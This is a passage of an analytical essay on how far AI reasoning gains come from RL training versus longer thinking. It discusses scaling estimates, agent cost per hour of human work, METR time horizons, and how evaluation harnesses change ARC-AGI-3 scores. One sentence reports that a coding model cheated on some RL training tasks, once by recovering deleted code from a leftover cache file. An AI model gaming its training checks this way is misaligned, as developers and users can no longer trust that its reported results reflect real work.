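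It takes a long run to tell a straight line from a bending curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Ord's o3 chart covers a far longer range, which is some evidence that the straight part is long, but the chart's last tenfold increase comes from a different model.

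### Older trade-offs from board games

Researchers had measured the trade-off between training and thinking before reasoning models existed. Ord cites two estimates, one by Andy Jones in 2021 and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI in 2023. According to Ord, 100 times as much training compute was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times as much compute at the time of use by both estimates.

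Ord uses this to compare RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. That is equivalent to 1,000 times as much thinking, which by the square-root rule is equivalent to 1,000², or a million, times as much RL. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, so a millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

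The figure of one million is much less certain than the square-root rule, because the calculation squares any error in the older estimate. If 100 times as much training compute equaled 250 times as much thinking time instead of 1,000 times, the result would be about 60,000.

Jones's result is also a poor basis for claiming that RL scales badly, because the training Jones studied was itself RL. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as coming from AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. On Ord's figures, 100 times as much RL was worth 1,000 times as much thinking in board games but only 10 times as much in o1. AlphaZero has no pre-training and thinks by searching through possible moves, so its rate may not carry over to language models, but an increase in RL can evidently replace a larger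 increase in thinking in at least some systems.

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found steady returns from RL in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They rated agents with a version of the Elo system used in chess, treating two agents' scores on the same game level as a match. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend from smaller experiments predicted results well at up to 100 times their compute. The average game score did not extrapolate this way. RL's slope can therefore look dependable in one unit of measurement and not in another, and Ord's slopes are all in percentage points.

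One of Ord's explanations for poor scaling in language models is that RL supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. A constant disadvantage of that size would shift the training line to the right without flattening it, but answers that lengthen during training could flatten it. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps then has half the slope when plotted against compute instead of steps. Developers can reduce this effect by keeping attempts short while the model is still learning simple problems.

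### What ten times as much RL costs

Poor scaling did not matter much while RL was a tiny part of training. If RL uses ρ times as much compute as pre-training, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10ρ) / (1 + ρ)

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total after ten times as much RL | Break-even deployment cost, as a multiple of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 0.04 |
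| 10% | 1.8 times | 0.4 |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 2.1 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 3.8 |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have been like the first row. In that case, OpenAI would have used about a tenth more training compute and saved its users from needing three times as many tokens. By July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL was using as much compute as pre-training, as in the third row. From that point on, using ten times as much RL compute requires at least 5.5 times as much total training compute.

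The last column compares the cost of ten times as much RL, paid once, with the cost of getting the same improvement by using 3.2 times as many tokens on every answer. The longer answers add about 2.2 times the original deployment bill. In the third row, more RL is cheaper if deployment at the original answer length would cost more than 2.1 times as much as training. This break-even point never rises above about 4.2, however large RL becomes. Ord notes that frontier companies already spend more on deployment than on training. More RL could therefore be worth buying for a very widely used model well after it becomes expensive, provided the company can afford the training run and the square-root rule still holds.

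Counting operations may understate the cost of scaling up RL. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pre-training 15% to 35%, because RL spends much of its time generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pre-training. If the two stages start with equal compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total number of operations by 5.5 but the total cost of training by 7.

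### Distilling long reasoning into later models

The calculation also assumes that developers must run RL from scratch for each new model. They can instead train the new model to imitate an earlier model's chains of thought, which is a form of distillation.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large training programme in which the team periodically trained a fresh copy of the model on successful solutions from its RL runs, then resumed RL from there. About a million solutions were enough for the copy to match the performance of the model that had written them. When a better base model became available, the team used the same method to transfer the earlier progress to it. Solutions from several strong checkpoints worked better than solutions from the last one alone, perhaps because their greater variety left the model more to explore when RL resumed.

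Distillation of this kind reduces training compute but doesn't necessarily shorten answers, because a model that learns from long solutions will probably write long ones too. The Microsoft team tried selecting the shortest solutions, but this worked less well than choosing at random. It also raised the limit on answers from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during RL and removed the length penalty at the last stage, so the model improved while being allowed to think for longer. To replace thinking time with training, a developer has to shorten the reasoning without lowering performance. Boizard and colleagues did this for mathematics in small models, using mixed training data.

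RL can also reduce how much thinking a model needs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that a penalty on thinking time produced three phases on tests such as the AIME. The model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. A chart of score alone would show little benefit from the second phase, so an exchange rate between training compute and thinking time calculated from that chart would undervalue the training.

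### Ord's forecast a year later

In October 2025, Ord expected that another tenfold increase in RL would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November paper version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. If RL and pre-training began at equal compute, 100 times as much RL would multiply total training compute by about 50.

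This has held up well as a forecast of compute requirements. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a coding model that had 20 times as much RL as its predecessor on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. For Cursor, the next tenfold increase in RL would take at least 5.5 times as much compute as all the training so far.

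Gains from RL have continued, however. Composer 1.5 kept improving on Cursor's internal coding benchmark as RL increased, especially on hard tasks, Cursor reports. Microsoft AI describes steady improvement over thousands of RL steps, and Meta reports the same for Muse Spark on tasks it had not trained on. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that increased RL compute was producing major gains in capability.

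These reports neither contradict Ord's slopes nor confirm the exchange rate. Microsoft and Meta both describe the improvement as log-linear, like the lines in the o1 charts, and continuing that pattern would take very large amounts of compute. Measuring the exchange rate again would require a training curve at a fixed answer length and a thinking curve for the same model. Microsoft raised its token limit during training, Meta counted training steps rather than operations, and Cursor gave no token counts with its result.

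Ord's broader worry, that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, looks wrong so far. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat their predecessors with fewer tokens or at lower cost, so longer thinking probably doesn't explain their gains. But better pre-training may account for much of the improvement, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL either model had. The leading companies may still be within the 10 to 100 times that Ord allowed for.

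Labs scaling up RL may run short of sufficiently hard problems before cost limits them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains that during RL the model began to solve most of its training problems, which left little to learn from. Cursor therefore used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and selected or created harder ones as training went on. The model then found ways to cheat on some of them, in one case by recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file. Meanwhile, Cursor and SpaceXAI were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, rather than relying only on more RL for the existing one.

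## Whether more tokens mean more thinking or larger tasks

Most of the comparisons so far count tokens on a fixed set of questions. Token counts are harder to compare for AI agents because newer models take on longer jobs. A newer model may build a whole feature where an older one fixed a single bug, and it would need more tokens for that even if it thought no harder about each line of code. Some of the growth in test-time compute may therefore come from larger tasks.

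### Measuring the size of a task

The evaluation group METR measures a task's size by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, and averages their successful times. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as

log-odds of success = β × (log H − log h)

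Here h is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

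### Cost as a fraction of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to separate larger tasks from more thinking. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues for measuring an agent's cost against what a person would cost for the same task:

f = c / (w × h)

The agent's cost is c, the human hourly wage is w, and the human time is h. If an old model A and a new model B each work on the longest tasks they can manage, and the wage stays the same, then

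c_B / c_A = (h_B / h_A) × (f_B / f_A)

The first factor on the right is the growth in task size. The second is the growth in the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost, and Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from this factor. The fraction can't keep rising for long, because eventually the agent costs as much as the person. A gain at a constant fraction doesn't bring the agent any closer to that limit, so it could be repeated.

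Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $6. The table shows how the costs compare on longer tasks if, each time task length doubles, the agent's cost doubles or rises eightfold.

| Human time | Human cost | Agent's cost if it doubles | Agent's cost if it rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $6 (5%) | $6 (5%) |
| 2 hours | $240 | $12 (5%) | $48 (20%) |
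| 4 hours | $480 | $24 (5%) | $384 (80%) |
| 8 hours | $960 | $48 (5%) | $3,072 (320%) |

In the first case, the agent uses eight times as much compute on the eight-hour task, but none of the increase counts as inference scaling. In the second, the fraction quadruples at every step, and the agent becomes more expensive than the person at about four and a half hours. (These are costs per attempt. An agent that succeeds half the time costs twice as much per success.)

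Greenblatt expects real models to behave like the first case on shorter tasks, then reach a point where extra compute helps much less. Better models would be somewhat cheaper throughout and would stay in the first, cheap regime for longer. The post's charts illustrate this with invented data. Greenblatt explicitly presents as a suspicion the claim that progress in 2025 came mostly from extending the cheap regime. The post allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

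*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides some independent support for the general shape. It tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Several systems improved quickly at small budgets, but at larger ones the gain from each tenfold increase was at most constant. The study measured solution quality rather than task length, so it can't show whether token use rises in proportion to task length.

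Greenblatt's measure can show whether a gain is affordable, but not how much of it came from training. Suppose model B can do eight-hour tasks with eight times the tokens that model A used for one-hour tasks. B would fail the long tasks with A's token budget, so changing the model first credits the gain to longer thinking. If A had already stopped improving with more tokens, eight times the budget wouldn't help it, so changing the budget first credits the gain to training. In that case, the gain is nearly all interaction, meaning that it depends on having both the new model and the larger budget.

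### How tokens grow with human time

The most direct evidence on whether longer tasks need proportionally more tokens comes from AISI, which took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. These minimums rose with human time as a power law:

tokens = k × h^α

The exponent α was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, so the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost if the price per token is constant. With 0.7, it needs five times the tokens, so the fraction halves. An exponent above 1 would make the fraction rise with task length. At 1.3, for example, a task ten times as long needs 20 times the tokens. The eightfold case in the table has an exponent of 3. The published range therefore favours Greenblatt's view.

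However, the figures AISI gives to illustrate the exponent don't fit it. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so a millionfold increase in tokens would imply an exponent of nearly 1.8. The token figures are loose, but the discrepancy matters because an exponent above 1 would mean that token use grows faster than task length rather than more slowly. AISI says the full analysis is forthcoming.

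The minimums are also a poor guide to how many tokens reliable work takes. AISI estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this 80% horizon from about 2 hours of human work to 14, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million to 3.6 million. Many runs would have used fewer tokens than the limit. Still, these figures suggest that today's models need more tokens per hour of human work on the longest tasks they can do, even if the minimums don't show it.

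The time a human needs for a task is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems that experts had grouped by how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between the experts' time estimates and tokens used was only 0.32, and about 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. These results are compatible with AISI's power law, because the problems cover a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's and the study averaged over all runs instead of taking the successful run that used the fewest tokens. But they mean that the fraction of human cost is more meaningful as an average over many tasks than for a single task.

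A longer task isn't always much harder for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Greenblatt's formula treats both as a tenfold increase in task size. That makes sense for a customer comparing bills but is less useful for judging how much a model has improved.

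### The hourly cost of an agent

Greenblatt was partly responding to Ord, who had reached a more pessimistic view in December 2025. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its time horizon by the hours the task takes a human. Dividing that hourly cost by the human hourly wage gives Greenblatt's fraction.

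The calculation uses a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. Ord marks two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point" is where a further 10% of spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. Human labor on the chart costs $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3.

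The models cost far more per hour near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost of a task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or nearly tenfold for each doubling of length, a steeper rise than the eightfold case in the table. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as a person.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points, and calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. I think the evidence is weaker. Ord describes the correlation at the sweet spots as weak, there are few models, and the chart doesn't plot cost against release date. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were still estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. Two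 comparisons also point against a rise. Grok 4 is newer and stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had the same lowest hourly cost. GPT-5 managed longer tasks than o3 at about a third of the hourly cost, and an error in the price estimates that affected both models equally would not change that ratio.

In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Ord replied that METR's cost curves for successive OpenAI models mostly cross. Only o1-preview was worse than its successors throughout, and each of the others was cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. A chart by number of tokens also shows o1 ahead of o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, so extra RL had apparently not made the newer models better at every budget. Ord added that even when a new curve is better everywhere, the sweet spot and the saturation point can become more expensive, in total and per hour.

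That last point holds for the saturation point but not for the hourly cost at the sweet spot. Suppose the old model's sweet spot is a one-hour task for $5. If the new model is at least as good at every budget, it can do a task of an hour or more for $5, so its lowest hourly cost can't exceed $5 an hour. That cost can rise only if the curves cross, so this part of Ord's case depends on whether the crossings are real.

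Greenblatt answered that they may not be, because METR's curves show what happens when an agent that expects a large budget is cut off early, not the best performance possible at each cost. An agent that leaves part of the work until its budget is nearly gone will score poorly at low cost, as GPT-5 does. Ord accepted the point. METR explains that it counts unfinished runs as failures, and warns that comparing token use between models can mislead because the software around them differs. Cutting an agent off early has the same problem as cutting off a chain of thought to test short thinking.

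The objection also weakens a point Ord made in Greenblatt's favour. On some of METR's curves, the horizon at first grows as the fifth power of spending or faster, which would make longer tasks much cheaper per hour. But an agent that submits its work late would produce a steep rise like this even if it could have finished short tasks cheaply.

### Whether cost or task length grows faster

A reader's comment on Redwood Research's website proposes a simple test, which is to compare how quickly inference costs and time horizons double. If costs double every D_c months and horizons every D_h months, the fraction of human cost changes each year by a factor of

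2^(12/D_c − 12/D_h)

In AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein tentatively estimated that horizons had recently been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. The fraction would rise only if costs grew faster than that. At the longer-term rate, with horizons doubling every seven months, costs would have to grow more than about 3.3-fold a year.

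According to rough figures in Ord's article, the number of tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the time horizon grew several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Tokens per hour of human work therefore rose perhaps 20 or 30 times, and models also became much larger. This suggests that agents now do more computation relative to the size of the task. It doesn't show that their cost as a fraction of human cost rose as much, because computation became cheaper and METR often lets models run well past the point where they stop improving.

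Agents still seem to have cost a small fraction of what people cost in 2025. Rein said that under METR's limit of about 8 million tokens, an agent cost at most a tenth as much as a qualified person on longer tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that a task cost $24.79 on average for human workers and $0.94 and $2.39 for two agents, or about 4% and 10% of the human cost. Someone may still have to check the agents' work. Even at 10%, an agent's cost relative to task size could rise tenfold before it lost its price advantage. Rein nevertheless expected very long tasks to become expensive.

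In July 2026, METR tested how far that advantage extends on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which spending on a person starts to produce more improvement than spending the same amount on the agent. METR estimates that human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed.

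GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had horizons of up to about $3,000. Greenblatt predicted this pattern, in which better models stay cheaper than people up to larger budgets. But the newer models lost this advantage well before their runs ended. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, with a limit of $10,000 a run. People would have needed roughly $2,500 to $3,750 for the same gains, so a run that used its full budget cost about three or four times as much as human labour. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so these results reflect the cost of the whole agent and only partly the cost of its thinking.

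Testing the latest models the same way will require new tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, so an hourly cost calculated from them would be too.

### Why the correction matters for agents but not for the AIME

Dividing a model's token cost by the human cost of the same task can greatly change the result when a new model attempts longer tasks. Suppose model A has a one-hour horizon and uses 1 million tokens on a task of that length, while model B has an eight-hour horizon and uses 12 million. At the same price per token, the twelvefold increase in tokens is the product of an eightfold increase in task size and a 1.5-fold increase in cost relative to a human. On a logarithmic scale, larger tasks account for 84% of the growth in tokens.

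The correction also changes what counts as an equal budget. AISI found that the time horizon of the best models grew about 60% faster over the past year with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. As tasks get longer, the cost of a fixed number of tokens becomes a smaller fraction of the cost of human labor, so holding tokens constant can understate progress on agent tasks.

Every model attempts the same problems on a test such as the AIME, so the human time cancels out, and a thirtyfold increase in tokens is a thirtyfold increase in the fraction of human cost. Ord's breakdown of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore unchanged.

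The fraction does show how much further such scaling could go. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, which would cost $24 at $120 an hour. A 20,000-token answer at $15 per million tokens costs 30 cents, or about 1.3% of the $24. Another thirtyfold increase in thinking would bring the fraction to almost 40%, leaving little room for further increases.

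## What laboratories do not publish and how this distorts estimates

Outsiders can measure how long a task takes a human by paying professionals to do it. But usually only the developer has the information needed to divide a gain between training and thinking: which model it started from, how much computation it used for RL, what else it changed, how large the model is, how long the training tasks were, and what software ran the test. Without this information, estimates have a wider margin of error, and more often than not they make RL training look more important than it was.

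### The starting model

The two analyses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet assume that Anthropic built it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an assumption that Epoch AI admits requires "reading some tea leaves". If Anthropic had already improved the older model in other ways, reasoning training started from a higher score, and both analyses overstate the gain from that training. Similarly, if OpenAI built o3 from GPT-4.1, an estimate that uses GPT-4o as the baseline includes improvements OpenAI had already made in GPT-4.1.

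DeepSeek's models have the opposite problem. DeepSeek-V3 had already learned from an early R1, so comparing V3 with the final R1 understates the benefit of reasoning training. (R1 also had some supervised fine-tuning, which inflates the estimate if the question is about RL alone.) Outsiders know that V3 learned from R1 only because DeepSeek disclosed it. If a company trained its next base model on its last reasoning model's answers without disclosing it, the same error would occur and outsiders could not correct for it.

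Doubt about the starting model can at least be turned into a range. Let G be the gain at equal tokens and u the unknown share of it that comes from a better starting model. Then

RL training's part = (1 − u) × G

Ord estimated that Claude gained 9 points on GPQA Diamond at equal token counts and another 15 from longer thinking. The last column below excludes the points due to the better starting model because they are unrelated to reasoning.

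| Share of the 9 points due to a better starting model | Points left for RL training | Thinking's share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 63% |
| Half | 4.5 | 77% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

So a better starting model would strengthen Ord's conclusion that longer thinking accounts for most of the gain, at least when we change the model first.

The top of the range is less certain because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a finished product with its own post-training. If Anthropic started from an earlier, rougher version that scored 50% instead of 55%, RL would have added up to 14 points at equal tokens, and thinking's share would fall to 52%.

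Publishing the starting model's score would let us replace the range with a single estimate. If Anthropic reported that this model scored 58%, for example, we would attribute 6 points of the gain to RL and 71% of the rest to thinking.

### RL compute and everything else that changed

The relative figures that Ord found for the compute axes of the o1 charts give the slopes of the lines, but they don't show how much compute RL used compared with pre-training. For that comparison, Ord relies on a widespread belief that even o3's RL used much less than the roughly 10^25 operations used in pre-training. Ord also estimates that by October 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled, but this estimate is no better supported.

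This gap mainly distorts estimates of how much RL helps. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 for the same score, which fits Ord's exchange rate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. If it had a hundred times as much, each tenfold increase in RL helped only as much as 1.7 times as much thinking. If it had three times as much, each tenfold increase helped as much as ten times as much thinking. Anyone who underestimates GPT-5's RL compute will therefore overestimate the returns to RL.

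RL is also rarely the only thing that changes between two releases. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the product of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". As with GPT-5.5, performance curves alone can't divide the gap between Astra and its predecessor among these causes. Attributing the whole gap to RL overstates RL's contribution, unless one of the other changes lowered the score. The formula above also applies here, with u covering every change other than RL, and for most recent models u could take almost any value.

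### Model size and the lengths seen in training

When a new model is larger than the old one, as GPT-5.5 may be, comparing them at equal tokens gives the new model more test-time compute, so the estimated gain from training includes the gain from that extra compute. The comparison underestimates the gain from training when the new model is smaller.

Outsiders also don't know the lengths of the training tasks, so they can rarely detect what Tillman calls compute extrapolation. When they divide a gain between training and longer thinking, the direction of the error depends on the token budget used in the test. Suppose the developer trained the old model with up to 100,000 tokens per task and the new one with up to a million. In a test at a million tokens, the old model may stop improving long before the limit, and the new model's lead will look like better reasoning in general when it is partly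 practice at long tasks. In a test at 5,000 tokens, the new model may do worse than it could have with a little practice at short answers, so outsiders will attribute too little of the gain to training and too much to longer thinking.

### Parallel attempts and the software around the model

Some products probably run several attempts at once and combine them. Google has described the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 as exploring several hypotheses in parallel, so its score probably reflects a harness as well as a model. If the token count includes every attempt, the extra attempts count as longer thinking. If it includes only the attempt that produced the answer, the extra attempts are left out and the improvement looks like better training.

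The best-documented harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, runs models in two ways. Its standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% for $24,200 with the standard harness and 100% for $4,100 with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

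For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has results at every effort level, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |

Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points with the standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, where the score has little room to rise. Depending on the setup, an evaluator could conclude from the same model and games that thinking matters a great deal or barely at all.

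With the standard harness, the maximum-effort run cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning, presumably because reasoning before moving reduced the number of wasted moves. An evaluator who used the effort setting as a proxy for total test-time compute would therefore rank these two runs in the wrong order.

The adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning set to "none". If that setting turns off hidden reasoning, as its name implies, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain must come from the model keeping a better record of the game rather than from thinking.

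Comparing models run with different harnesses can greatly inflate the apparent gain. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% with the official harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different one, a rise of 92 points in one generation. With the official harness for both, the rise is 55 points, which is still enormous, assuming that harness didn't change in between. The other 37 points, or 40% of the total, come from the difference in harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the 99.9% on the same grounds.

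The order of the changes matters here as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Changing the harness first would therefore credit the harness with closer to 25 points than 37. Sol also used a sixth as many output tokens, so on a chart of score against tokens, a change like this looks the same as better training.

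OpenAI defends its own settings as matching how it trains its models and how customers use them. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard harness measures how models perform under equal conditions and the adapter measures what a customer can get. But the standard harness lowers some models' scores more than others. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness but only 2.5 with an adapter. On the standard harness, both trail Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 81.2%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

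### What outsiders measure instead

Paid access is the best substitute outsiders have for unpublished data. Providers bill for reasoning tokens even when they hide the text, so an evaluator can run the model and count them, as Epoch AI did for Claude. These counts reliably record what was billed, but they leave out any work the provider doesn't bill for. Evaluators may also count different things. McFadyen and colleagues include input, output and reasoning tokens in their budgets, while others count only output. The difference is large for an agent that rereads its history at every step. Many published tests also don't state a token limit. To compare them, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert a limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro into about 16 million tokens, and a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench into about 7.3 million. The limits commonly used on SWE-Bench Pro ranged from about 473,000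 to about 16 million tokens, a 34-fold difference.

Prices are a poor guide to model size, but a public price list makes them more useful for comparing token use. GPT-6.2 Astra's prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's for input and output tokens, according to IBTimes UK, and 60% lower for cached input. On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter at maximum effort, the bill fell from $17,300 for GPT-6 Astra to $4,100 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the price cut would have reduced it only to $6,900. If no other prices changed, the newer model must have used at least 41% fewer tokens, weighted by their old prices, and up to 70% fewer if nothing was cached.

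The same calculation for the best standard-harness scores gives the opposite result. The bill fell from $26,100 to $24,200, or 7%, which is less than the smallest price cut, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have used at least 16% more tokens than its predecessor. Whether the newer model uses fewer tokens therefore depends on the harness.

Response times are a less reliable guide to token use. Across both sets of games and all effort levels, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra ran 3.66 times as fast with the adapter. On the games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. Someone who estimated token use from the speedup alone, assuming that time was proportional to tokens, would have inferred a 73% reduction. These figures are for one model from one company, and comparisons between companies are likely to be less accurate.

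Open models remove most of the guesswork, since researchers can choose the starting model, the RL and the length limit. The controlled runs by Zavidnyi and colleagues, for example, are trustworthy evidence about mechanisms but much weaker evidence about the size of the effects. A result from a model with 4 billion parameters and a short RL run may not carry over to a far larger commercial model trained with far more RL, and nobody can check whether it does without the figures that companies withhold.

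### What laboratories have disclosed

Companies sometimes publish part of the missing information. xAI's chart for Grok 4, in which RL and pre-training compute looked about equal, is one of the few public indications of how much RL a leading model received. Readers can use a ratio like this to work out how much more compute another tenfold increase in RL would take, but they can't tell what the RL achieved without a score for the same model before RL.

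Release posts have become more informative about thinking. Ord's checks at equal tokens depend on OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, and the charts for GPT-6.2 also compare models by price. On most of them, thezvi writes, the best scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are similar, but OpenAI's models reach any given score for much less money. OpenAI selected the charts to look that way, thezvi warns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is more neutral. It connects each model's points at different reasoning levels to give a rough performance curve.

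Google DeepMind went further in October 2026 and published an account of what was driving its progress. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than a speed-up from AI doing the research. The company's report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

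This is unusually candid, but it addresses a related question. "More computing power" could mean more pre-training, more RL or more thinking per answer, and the explanation fits all three equally well. It also didn't settle the question it was meant to answer. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) describes an interview at the end of November in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of development and the recent gains to advances in AI self-improvement. The explanation may have changed with the models released after Argon. But the October report included a measurement and a significance test, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

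### Why companies keep the rest secret

The strongest commercial reason for withholding a model's full reasoning is that rivals could use it for distillation. Microsoft AI could transfer its own RL progress to a fresh model through written solutions alone, so a company that published its models' full reasoning would give away much of what it paid for in RL. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for the GPT-6.2 models, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

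Ord notes that companies often treat training curves as confidential. A competitor could use a curve of score against RL compute to decide how much to spend and when to stop, which the first company may have learned through expensive failures. If companies published model sizes, customers and rivals could combine them with public prices to estimate profit margins.

Commercial secrecy explains only part of what laboratories withhold, because much of the information needed to roughly split the gains between better reasoning and longer thinking would be little help to anyone trying to copy the model. Examples are the starting model's score on a few benchmarks and the average number of tokens behind a headline result. xAI revealed a rough ratio of RL to pre-training without revealing its recipe.

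### What better reporting would settle

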